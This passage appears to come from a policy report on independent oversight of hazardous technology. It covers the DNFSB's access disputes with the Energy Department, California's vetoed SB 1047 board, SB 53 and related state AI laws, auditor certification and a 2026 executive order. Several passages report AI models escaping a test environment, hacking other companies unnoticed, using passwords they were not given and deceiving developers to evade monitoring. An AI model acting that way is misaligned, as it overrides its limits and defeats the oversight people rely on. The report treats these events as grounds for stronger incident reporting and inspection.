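| 2019-1 | Accident hazards at Pantex, a weapons assembly plant in Texas | Accepted | Closed in January 2025, after almost six years |
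| 2019-2 | Tritium facilities at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina | Rejected | The board asked for yearly progress reports |
| 2020-1 | The department's nuclear safety rules | Accepted | Still open in July 2026 |
| 2023-1 | Moving radioactive material around Los Alamos | Accepted | Still open in May 2026 |

Four cases are too few to give a reliable acceptance rate, but they show that carrying out an accepted recommendation can take years. The department finished its work on 2019-1 in January 2024, nearly five years after the board issued it. It accepted 2023-1 within four months and sent a plan that October, but a year later it had reported sending only one of the plan's six items.

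The Department of Energy says the work usually takes more than a year because the safety problems are large and technically complex. This is plausible for a change that affects ten sites. But the one-year limit puts little pressure on the department, since it can explain any delay in the annual report it has to write anyway.

The board can keep pressing the department after a rejection. When the Secretary turned down Recommendation 2019-2, the board required a yearly report on safety at the tritium facilities, which handle a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. In October 2024, according to the department, the site adopted a new safety analysis with extra controls. The department's account doesn't show whether the board's persistence caused this.

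### Reporting requirements, investigations and inspectors

The board rarely makes formal recommendations and does most of its work by letter. In fiscal 2024 it sent the department 20 letters with technical reports on safety issues. Half contained a reporting requirement, which is a formal demand for a written report, a briefing or both, usually by a date the board sets.

One such demand concerned a plutonium plant planned for Savannah River. The designers had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire and get out before receiving any radiation dose. The board pointed out that the department's other plutonium plants did not rely on this assumption. The department has since added local alarms, better fire suppression and stronger containers to the design, and the board commended the changes in May 2025. These design changes are better evidence of the board's influence than an acceptance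 letter.

The department can also comply without agreeing. In June 2025 the board asked about the aging hoists at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico where workers may need the hoists to escape. At a briefing that September, the department agreed that the hoists might be unreliable but not that they were a safety problem. It was already having one of the shafts repaired.

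The board can open an investigation as well. After workers at Pantex complained about quality checks on parts that keep nuclear explosives safe during assembly, the board investigated and in October 2025 listed 19 possible improvements. It can also hold public hearings and, according to DNFSB's *Board Tools*, subpoena testimony or information for them.

Much of the board's routine knowledge comes from its own staff. Resident inspectors at five of the ten sites write weekly reports, and engineers write monthly reports on the other five. The board posts all of them on its website, so the public can read about a problem long before the board makes a recommendation about it.

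### The 2018 order and the 2019 amendment

The 1988 law required the Secretary to give the board "ready access" to facilities, staff and information. It allowed the Secretary to withhold information from unauthorized people, but did not limit refusals to that reason.

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which set new rules for dealing with the board. Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites* reported that the order sharply limited the board's access to contractors, who know most about daily operations. The department also said it could refuse access to anything outside the board's jurisdiction and could decide for itself what fell outside it. The deputy secretary of energy tried and failed to reassure the board's four members at a public hearing.

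Congress rewrote the provision in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019. It replaced "ready access" with "prompt and unfettered access" and allowed only the exceptions listed in the section. Under these, the Secretary can turn away a person who lacks the right security clearance or doesn't need the access for their work. Congress also required access regardless of the hazard category the Secretary assigns to a facility, so the department can no longer keep the board out by rating a building as low-risk. The board must report any denials to Congress every six months.

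The amended law also forbids the board from publishing protected information it receives, including "deliberative process information", which covers drafts and internal advice. This rule would make little sense if the department could withhold such material from the board.

The department replaced the 2018 order in June 2020, and in 2022 the two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding on access. The new arrangement seems to have worked for a while. In fiscal 2025 the department answered 181 requests with more than 3,000 documents. Summers (2025), then the board's acting chairman, had no denials to report to Congress for the first half of that year.

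### The refusals of 2026

The department began leaving more requests unanswered in October 2025. In January, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons program, cut the board's staff off from a regular call about safety at its sites. On March 10, 2026, two senior department officials issued a memo with "clarifying instructions" on dealing with the board. They again claimed that the Secretary could refuse access on grounds of jurisdiction without the board's agreement.

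The DNFSB (2026) replied in an April 29 letter to the Secretary that the law requires access to whatever "the Board considers necessary". That phrase is not among the changes Congress made in 2019, so it was probably already in the law when the department made the same claim in 2018. Congress added stronger wording around the phrase, but the dispute later resumed.

The department can argue for withholding some information because the board's authority covers only defense nuclear facilities, and the law excludes some activities, such as the transport of nuclear explosives. The Nevada National Security Site also has other facilities, and officials there began blacking out passages they considered unrelated to defense nuclear work. But problems in one part of a site can affect another. In Recommendation 2020-1, the board had warned that aging utilities and site services could make safety systems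 less reliable. If the department decides which passages are relevant, the board can't check whether it chose correctly.

Board staff raised the refusals with the Nevada field office's lawyer on April 16, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). By July the DNFSB (2026) was telling Congress that its access problems were the worst in its history, and it listed eight explicit denials in six months. Officials had refused one report because it was "deliberative or pre-decisional", although the 2019 amendment appears to cover such material. They had kept two technical reviews, which supported permanent exemptions from the nuclear safety rule at Pantex, "strictly for internal purposes". They had also withheld a schedule of upcoming subcritical experiments, which are weapons tests designed to stop short of a self-sustaining chain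 reaction.

In what may be the most serious case, the department never formally refused. Board staff wanted to review the electrical testers used on nuclear explosives at Pantex, since a stray current could be dangerous. They asked for 33 documents and held two meetings with NNSA and its laboratories. On March 11, the day after the memo, NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction. The board told Congress in July that it had been unable to carry out the review.

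The board asked the Secretary in April either to grant the outstanding requests or to deny them formally within 30 days, but the Secretary did not reply. The board now calls such long silences "constructive" denials and reports them to Congress along with the explicit ones. It can do little more on its own. Anyone drafting a rule that requires an AI company to respond would need to decide what happens if the company doesn't.

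### One member and no quorum

The board needs three members for a quorum. It lacked a quorum from October 2023 to July 2024, and lost it again on January 31, 2025, after its chair, Joyce Connery, left. Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, left that October. Patricia Lee has been the only member since, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

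The 2019 law that strengthened the board's access also made it harder to keep the seats filled. In 2018 outside reviewers had found the board divided and dysfunctional, and Congress responded by barring members from staying past the end of their terms unless they were needed to preserve a quorum. Since the board had already lost its quorum, Summers could not stay on. Replacing members is slow because the president has to nominate them and the Senate has to confirm them, which took more than a year for both Lee and Summers. A five-year term also starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty, so Lee had only about three years left when sworn in.

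GAO reported that after a year without a quorum, the board can offer little more than non-binding advice. Board officials told GAO that it could not issue recommendations or hold hearings. These limits seem to apply only after the full year, since the board issued Recommendation 2023-1 in January 2024, three months into its first period without a quorum. In a later period, it reached the one-year mark on January 31, 2026. Without hearings, the board has probably also lost the use of its subpoenas, just as the department was starting to withhold documents.

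The board has kept working. Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to issue reporting requirements. Inspectors still visit the sites and publish their reports, and Lee signs letters to the Secretary and reports to Congress. But nobody can start the procedure in section 2286d, so the Secretary has no new recommendations to answer.

The agencies disagree about how far the Secretary must still cooperate with the board. In 2025 department officials told GAO that the state of the board did not affect their daily dealings with it. By April 2026, according to the board, some career officials were blaming the lack of a quorum for unanswered requests. The board maintains that the duty to cooperate doesn't depend on how many members it has. The law on access supports this position, since it makes no exception for a board without a quorum. But if GAO is right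 that the board can now give only non-binding advice, the department may doubt that it has to obey a reporting requirement issued by the staff.

In July, Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* described Lee as still the only member. The access dispute remained unresolved in late November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on the records the board could not see. Lee's term ends in October 2027, and the board will then have no members unless the Senate confirms someone first.

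## Setting the board's job and choosing its members: California's Board of Frontier Models

Unlike the ACRS and the DNFSB, whose advice can be rejected, California's Board of Frontier Models would have had a binding vote, though only on the general rules for frontier developers and never on a particular model. State Senator Scott Wiener proposed the board in his bill SB 1047. The Assembly passed the final version 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, both from Wiener's office. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, so the board never met. The only evidence about its design is the bill's text and the debate over it.

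### The nine seats

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) proposed adding section 11547.6 to the state's Government Code. The section would have placed the board in the Government Operations Agency, part of the governor's administration, and given it nine seats from January 1, 2026.

| Seats | Who fills them | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A member of the open-source community, which shares software for anyone to use and modify | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
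| 1 | A member of the AI industry | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | An expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | An expert in AI safety | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | An expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 2 | Academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
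| 2 | Anyone; the bill sets no qualification | Senate Rules Committee |

Members could not take instructions from anyone or hold a job that conflicted with their duties. They also could not have a financial interest in an entity the board regulated, either when they joined or while they served. But they served "at the pleasure" of whoever had appointed them, so they could be dismissed at any time without a reason. Nobody could serve more than eight years in a row.

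These rules conflict, because the bill required members to ignore the governor's instructions but let the governor dismiss them for doing so. The governor would also have appointed five of the nine members. The section doesn't specify how many votes an approval needed, but if a simple majority was enough, the governor's appointees could have approved anything the governor's agency proposed over the objections of the four members chosen by the Legislature. The main restraint on the governor was that the Senate would have had to confirm any replacements.

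### The power to approve rules

The Government Operations Agency had to issue two regulations and a set of guidance by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. One regulation updated the computing thresholds that determined which models the law covered. The other set binding requirements for the auditors that developers had to hire each year. The guidance covered how to prevent "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused $500 million in damage. The board had to approve both regulations and the guidance before they could take effect.

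If the board had rejected a new threshold, the old one would have stayed in force. If it had rejected the first audit regulation, developers would still have needed auditors from January 2026, but the auditors would have had no binding state standards to follow. Rejecting the guidance would have mattered less, because developers would only have had to consider it. The section did not set a deadline for the board's vote, require the board to explain a refusal, or let it write rules of its own.

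At first, the law would have covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. The agency could have changed the number of operations, but only the Legislature could have changed the dollar amount, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation.

Suppose that 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the price of computing then halves. Training a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would now cost $75 million, so the law would no longer cover it, even if the computing threshold were lowered. As computing became cheaper, the agency and the board could have narrowed the law's coverage but not widened it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) anticipated this problem and noted that solving it might take new legislation.

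### What the board could not see or stop

Developers had to publish their safety protocols and their auditors' reports, but they could redact passages to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information. The Attorney General could ask for the full versions. Developers also had to send the Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance and report any safety incident within 72 hours. The bill did not require the Attorney General to share these documents with the board, and it exempted the full protocols and audit reports from public records requests, so board members would have read the same redacted copies as the public.

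This would have made the board's one job harder. When setting thresholds, the agency had to consider how much computing power had gone into models identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm. If it had proposed raising the threshold to 10^27 operations on the grounds that smaller models had proved harmless, the board's nine experts might have voted without knowing that the Attorney General had three incident reports about smaller models.

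The bill did not require the board to publish findings, or any company or official to respond to it. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the Attorney General would have enforced that rule by suing, and a judge would have decided whether to order a halt. The board would have had no role in this process, even as an adviser.

A drafter could fix much of this by adding one sentence that gives board members access to the Attorney General's copies under the same confidentiality rules. An earlier draft went further and put the board in charge of the staff who received the documents.

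### From a division to a board

| Version (2024) | Who receives developers' documents | The board's role |
|---|---|---|
| March 20 | A Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | No board exists |
| July 3 | The same division, now in the Government Operations Agency | Five members directly supervise the division |
| Final text, August | The Attorney General | Nine members approve the agency's regulations and guidance |

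The March version had a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, but no board. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), it required developers to decide before training a model whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities. Those that did had to certify this to the division under penalty of perjury, and the rest had to put a safety protocol and other safeguards in place before training. The division would review yearly certifications, publish anonymized incident reports and advise the Attorney General on possible violations.

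The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer cannot test a model that doesn't exist yet. In June, the Assembly's privacy committee proposed amendments to drop the exemption for models certified as safe before training. All developers of covered models would instead have to assess the models' risks.

The same amendments created the board and gave the division two new powers, to accredit auditors and to change the computing thresholds. The committee reasoned that the division could now determine both whom the law covered and how strictly to enforce it. It wanted a board with seats for academia, industry and the open-source community to supervise the division, so that the division's work would be "fair and free of bias". The board therefore began as a check on the regulator, not on AI companies, which helps explain why nobody gave it tools for examining a company.

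The board would still have been well informed under the July 3 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), because the division it supervised would have received complete safety protocols, certifications and incident reports. The division would also have published summaries of its findings and charged fees to cover its costs. That draft no longer included the accreditation of auditors, one of the two powers that had prompted the committee to create a board.

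On July 23, Anthropic (2024) asked the Assembly Appropriations Committee to eliminate the division. The company argued that officials who had never developed a frontier model would be setting standards in a field with no established practices. It added that such an agency would have wide latitude and might act on its own opinions or political agenda. Anthropic preferred to let companies design their own protocols and to hold them liable if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. It thought the state would then have little need for a division and could give the Government Operations Agency the power to raise the thresholds.

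Anthropic was asking for lighter supervision of itself, but its point about inexperience had some support. When the company first applied its safety policy to a product launch, it had found many ambiguities, even though its leaders had spent months drafting the policy. A state office with no such experience could easily have written rules that didn't work. This also supports hiring people who have worked at frontier developers, which the letter doesn't consider.

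Wiener removed the division in mid-August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* attributes the change to stakeholders who worried about "excessive institutional overhead". Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The Government Operations Agency took over the thresholds, safety guidance and rules for auditors. The board grew from five members to nine, adding experts in weapons, infrastructure security and AI safety. According to Calvin, the board would still "oversee the work" of the agency, though the final text gave it only the power to approve what the agency wrote.

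The amendments benefited the public by requiring developers to publish redacted copies of their protocols and audit reports as well as send them to the state. But the bill gave nobody else the division's job of advising the Attorney General on violations, so the Attorney General would have received highly technical documents without any expert staff assigned to read them. The amendments also gave the board its experts but cut off its access to the documents they were best able to judge.

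In an August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) said that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". The company still worried that the agency could issue binding rules for auditors and that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm had occurred. Anthropic did not mention the board in the letter, so it probably did not expect the board to matter much.

### The veto and the replies

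The governor's main objection was to how the bill chose which models to regulate. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The bill also applied the same strict standards to a large model's most basic functions as to its use in high-risk settings. Newsom wanted rules that were based on evidence about actual risks and could keep up with the technology.

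The bill partly addressed the last point, because it would have had the agency and the board update the thresholds every year. But they could not have replaced computing power with a different measure of risk, and the $100 million minimum would have excluded small models however dangerous they were. Newsom's objection on that point was sound as a reading of the text, but that alone doesn't show whether having no law at all was justified.

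In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and wished that the governor's office had raised its concerns while the Legislature could still make changes. The veto left companies with voluntary commitments that nobody could enforce.

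The bill's three sponsors also responded to the veto. Calvin called it a gamble with public safety and warned that catastrophic threats might arrive quickly. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the influence of a wealthy industry. Sunny Gandhi of the youth group Encode Justice said that young people would have to live with the damage AI caused.

Newsom mentioned the board once in his veto message, in a neutral description of the bill, and Wiener and the sponsors didn't mention it in their statements. The veto is therefore weak evidence against an expert board for AI, although the Legislature didn't include one the next year in SB 53, which relies on disclosure.

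### Choosing members for a state board

SB 1047 reserved a seat for the AI industry and barred board members from having financial interests in regulated entities. Both rules are reasonable, but together they leave few candidates for that seat. Employees of frontier developers usually hold company stock, which would have disqualified them. A former employee who had sold the stock could have served, and so could someone from a smaller AI company. The bill's section on the board doesn't define a financial interest or set a minimum amount, so on a strict reading it might exclude a professor whose retirement fund holds shares in Google's parent company. A drafter should set a minimum and decide whether the ban covers unvested stock, consulting fees and research grants.

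Whether the board should have an industry seat depends on what the board does. A member from industry contributes knowledge, and if the board only advises, the official who receives the advice can discount any bias. But if the board votes on which companies the law covers, that member votes on their own industry's obligations. SB 1047 required the agency to consult industry, academics and the open-source community before writing regulations, so the board could have had the industry's views without giving the industry a vote. In the letter that opens the privacy committee's analysis, current and former employees of AI companies warned that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. For a board with a binding vote, recent experience at a frontier developer seems a better qualification than a current job in the industry.

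Service at pleasure lets the appointing authority quickly replace a member who is absent or incompetent, but it is a poor fit for a board that is supposed to check the person who appoints it. If members had fixed terms and could be dismissed only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty, they could vote against the governor's agency and keep their seats. Seats can go empty when fixed terms end, as happened at the DNFSB. The usual remedy is to let members stay until their successors arrive and to stagger the terms so they don't all end together.

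Dividing appointments among several authorities makes it harder for any one of them to control the board, but only if none appoints a majority. SB 1047 would have given four appointments to the governor, three to the Speaker and two to the Senate Rules Committee, so the board would have needed the support of at least one legislative appointee to approve anything. But a divided board might approve nothing, which under SB 1047 would have left old thresholds in place while the models changed.

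### Whether a president may dismiss members of a federal board

Congress has less freedom than a state legislature to protect board members from dismissal. Federal law allowed the president to dismiss the five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic commissioner for being out of step with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners.

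Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone else who uses it. The FTC uses that power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the ruling upset more than a century of practice and left lower courts to guess how far it reached.

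The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of agencies at will. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court also upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors in *Trump v. Cook* because of the central bank's distinct history, which a new AI board would not share.

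A federal copy of the Board of Frontier Models would probably fall under the new rule, because it would approve regulations that bind private companies. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a purely advisory body. The Court acknowledged that some offices created by Congress have no executive power, and it cited an earlier case that set apart powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An AI board that only reviewed documents and published reports might fit that description. Each power it gained over companies would make it harder to argue that the board had no executive power. Even a legal right to demand a company's test logs might count as enforcing the law against a private party.

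The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews federal counterterrorism programs and cannot regulate or penalize anyone, has already faced this question. Axios' *White House asks key government privacy watchdogs to resign* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the White House told the board's three Democratic members to resign or be fired, which would leave it with one member. Two of them sued, and the Associated Press' *Federal judge blocks Trump's firing of two Democratic members* reports that Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them in May. Walton wrote that if the president could dismiss members at will, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee".

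In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended their reinstatement. It later put the case on hold when the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Slaughter* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). In its *Slaughter* opinion, the Supreme Court doesn't decide what happens to such a board.

A drafter should also plan for the possibility that a court strikes down the members' protection against dismissal. When the Supreme Court has struck down such a protection, it has usually left the rest of the statute in force. If Congress gave an AI board strong powers because it expected the members to be independent, the board could keep those powers after the members lost their protection. Congress could write into the statute that certain powers lapse if that happens.

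The ruling rests on the part of the Constitution that defines the president's powers, so it doesn't prevent California from giving state board members fixed terms. California's way of dividing appointments would be harder to copy for a federal board. The Constitution reserves the appointment of federal officers to the president, the courts and the heads of departments, so the Speaker of the House could not choose members who vote on binding rules. Congressional leaders might be able to choose members of a board that only investigates and reports.

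Congress can still require Senate confirmation of members. The Congressional Research Service also suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party, but warns that such rules can slow an agency or stop it from acting. These rules suit a regulator better than a review board. A regulator without a quorum can't issue new rules, which at least prevents a president from using a few loyal members to rewrite the old ones. A review board mainly produces reports, so a president could silence it by dismissing enough members to leave it without a quorum.

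The privacy board needs three members to take official action, according to IAPP's *Trump administration looks to expel Democrat members from PCLOB*. The dismissals left it with fewer. The statute for an AI board could let the remaining members and staff keep inspecting and publishing without a quorum, as the DNFSB's resident inspectors do.

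## Giving reviewers a right to see inside AI companies

SB 1047's board would have voted on rules without seeing the incident reports that companies sent to the Attorney General. Since that bill's veto, California has passed three laws on frontier developers and their auditors. New York and Illinois have each passed one, and a California bill from December 2026 would station reviewers inside the companies. These measures range in strength from having an outsider read what a company has written about itself to making the company work alongside a reviewer it did not choose.

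### What SB 53 makes companies disclose

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts heavier duties on "large frontier developers", defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls it a "very light-touch approach".

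A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it looks for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. The framework must also cover the developer's use of outside evaluators. The law sets no standard for any of this, so a company that used no outside evaluators could probably comply by saying so. But a developer must follow its own framework, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

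Developers must also publish a transparency report for every new frontier model by the day of its release. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

Companies send two kinds of document only to the state, through California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services (OES). One is a report of any "critical safety incident", due within 15 days of its discovery. The other is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models, due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company picks. OES may show material about internal use only to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain it through a records request.

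The internal-use summaries are the closest SB 53 comes to a view inside a company, because they can cover models the public has never seen. But the company writes them, and the law doesn't let OES demand the assessments behind them.

Companies can also redact the public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for full versions, but SB 53 gives no state office a routine right to them. The five-year rule therefore mainly preserves evidence for a later lawsuit.

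SB 53 creates a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster, but it doesn't set up a review board. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030. The Legislature dropped them to meet opponents' concerns and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. It also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. Outside evaluators usually work under contract, so the law may not protect them if they go to the state, even though they are the people most likely to disagree with a company's account of its own risks.

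Supporters of this approach see it as a way to gather evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in bad policies if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing information that legislators can use when writing later laws. It serves that purpose poorly if the state never learns about the most informative events.

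### Incidents that the definition leaves out

Under SB 53, a company has to report an incident in these cases:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorization, and death or injury results.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
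- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

The Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked another company, does not clearly fit the rules. If the breach injured nobody and cost less than a billion dollars, only the rule about deception could apply. OpenAI would have had to decide whether its models had deceived it, rather than simply escaped, and whether the escape made a catastrophe materially more likely. It could have answered no to either question in good faith.

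Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) makes the same complaint, noting that it is unclear whether any incident in the past year met the threshold.

Late amendments partly caused the gap by narrowing some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Harm is a poor trigger for a report because it depends on what the model happens to reach. A model that escapes and finds an empty server has shown the same ability as one that finds a hospital's records. A better definition would list actions by the model, such as leaving its test environment or using a password it was not given, and require a report whatever the consequences.

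### The New York and Illinois laws

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. KPMG (2026) found the three state laws similar in outline, since each requires developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state. In California the information goes to the state's disaster agency, while in New York it goes to an oversight office that the law created in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The financial regulator's experience of examining reluctant companies may prove more useful than the disaster agency's knowledge of how to respond to incidents.

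Illinois comes closest to a registration system. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a developer covered by the state's law may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without "a current disclosure statement filed with the Agency" and paying a fee. A company that let its statement lapse would break the law by doing any of these things, so the state wouldn't have to prove that a particular model was dangerous. The Illinois law also provides for audits, which SB 53 does not, but those provisions don't start until January 1, 2028.

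*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the think tank American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against telling companies how to build or test their models, but a weaker one against a right to inspect, because a power to read test logs does not go out of date when the tests change.

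Other states are moving in the same direction. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks. KPMG suggests that the state laws could become a national standard in practice if Congress does not act. Any gap that other states copy from SB 53 would then become national too.

### Auditors with a state certificate: SB 813 and AB 1405

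On September 9, 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 lets the state certify independent verification organizations, which can review AI models and recommend ways to make them safer. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors.

SB 813 leaves most of the details to officials. The final text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is only 1,669 words. The Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements and certification criteria before an organization can apply.

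A June draft suggests what the criteria might contain. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), officials would have considered whether an organization could identify foreseeable risks, verify that a system's level of risk suited its purpose, and judge whether the system needed continued monitoring. Under the draft, ordinary auditors would check that a system met the law's minimum requirements, while verification organizations could also confirm that it went well beyond them.

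The June draft would have given the job of writing standards to a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. The governor would have appointed five members to four-year terms, two from AI businesses and one each from academia, civil society and labor. The Attorney General and the president of the state accountancy board would have held the other two seats, also for four-year terms. The Government Operations Agency now has that job, so lawmakers seem to have dropped the commission before Newsom signed the bill. This is the second time California has considered a standing expert body for AI without creating one.

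AB 1405 controls who may call themselves an auditor. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a registry of auditors must exist by January 1, 2029, and that nobody outside it may carry out a "covered AI audit" from then on. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A 2025 version of the bill, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, would have required auditors to enroll two years earlier, from January 1, 2027, pay a fee and give the state details of their methods.

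The law tries to keep auditors independent of the companies they audit. According to the digest published by CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, auditors cannot negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it or take on an audit if a financial or business relationship would likely impair their judgment. They also cannot punish their own employees for whistleblowing. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

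Under these rules the company still pays its auditor, which is the usual source of conflict. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes evaluators as people who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them. The 2025 version of AB 1405 prohibited auditors from having a financial interest in the audited company, except for whatever was necessary to perform the audit, which presumably meant the fee. It also barred them from working for the company for 12 months afterwards. There are few frontier developers, and an auditor with only two or three possible clients has a strong reason to keep each of them happy. In September more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators.

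Confidentiality can also stop a finding from reaching the state. Under the 2025 version, as described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*, auditors needed a company's written permission to disclose its confidential information, with a few exceptions, such as obeying a subpoena or answering an official inquiry from a regulator. An auditor who discovered that a model had stolen a password could therefore have told a regulator who asked about it, but might have had no right to raise the matter first. A drafter can solve this by letting auditors report serious risks to public safety to a named office without the company's permission.

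A bigger limitation is that nobody has to hire these auditors. In July 2026 the Assembly committee noted that California had not yet enacted a requirement for independent AI audits, and neither law appears to have changed that for frontier developers. Until the Legislature requires audits, a verification organization can inspect only what the company agrees to in the contract. The two laws prepare for a later requirement. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

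### Executive Order N-9-26 and the November recommendations

Newsom tried to speed things up nine days after signing the two laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* cites AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases without anyone noticing for months. The order gives the Government Operations Agency three deadlines.

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| November 16, 2026 | Recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws |
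| May 1, 2027 | Publish the criteria and application procedures for verification organizations |
| December 1, 2027 | Set up the auditor registry, 13 months before the statute requires it |

Nobody can sue the state for missing these dates, because the order creates no enforceable rights. Newsom will have left office before the two 2027 deadlines, but the work will probably continue. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

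The order asked the agency whether four changes were feasible and likely to work. The state could require large developers to accept verification organizations on site for periodic audits. Those organizations could check the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies now write without supervision. They could also run ongoing tests of a "kill switch" for frontier models. Finally, the state could expand the definition of a critical safety incident to cover losses of control like those of the summer.

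The agency published its answer on November 18, after consulting OES and four outside experts. It recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. It also recommended wider incident reporting, verified shutdown procedures, and emergency authority for the state to order a shutdown. The Governor of California adds a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

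Verification at every stage would give reviewers a much earlier view than SB 53, which requires a public report only when a model is released. It would also reduce the problem that companies know when periodic audits will happen. A company expecting auditors in early March could run its riskiest experiment in February or delay it until April, and the auditors would miss it even though the company hid and falsified nothing. Surprise visits help, but a reviewer who arrives at a secure building may spend the first day waiting for a badge and a computer account, which a reviewer who works there permanently would already have.

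### AB 1 and embedded evaluators

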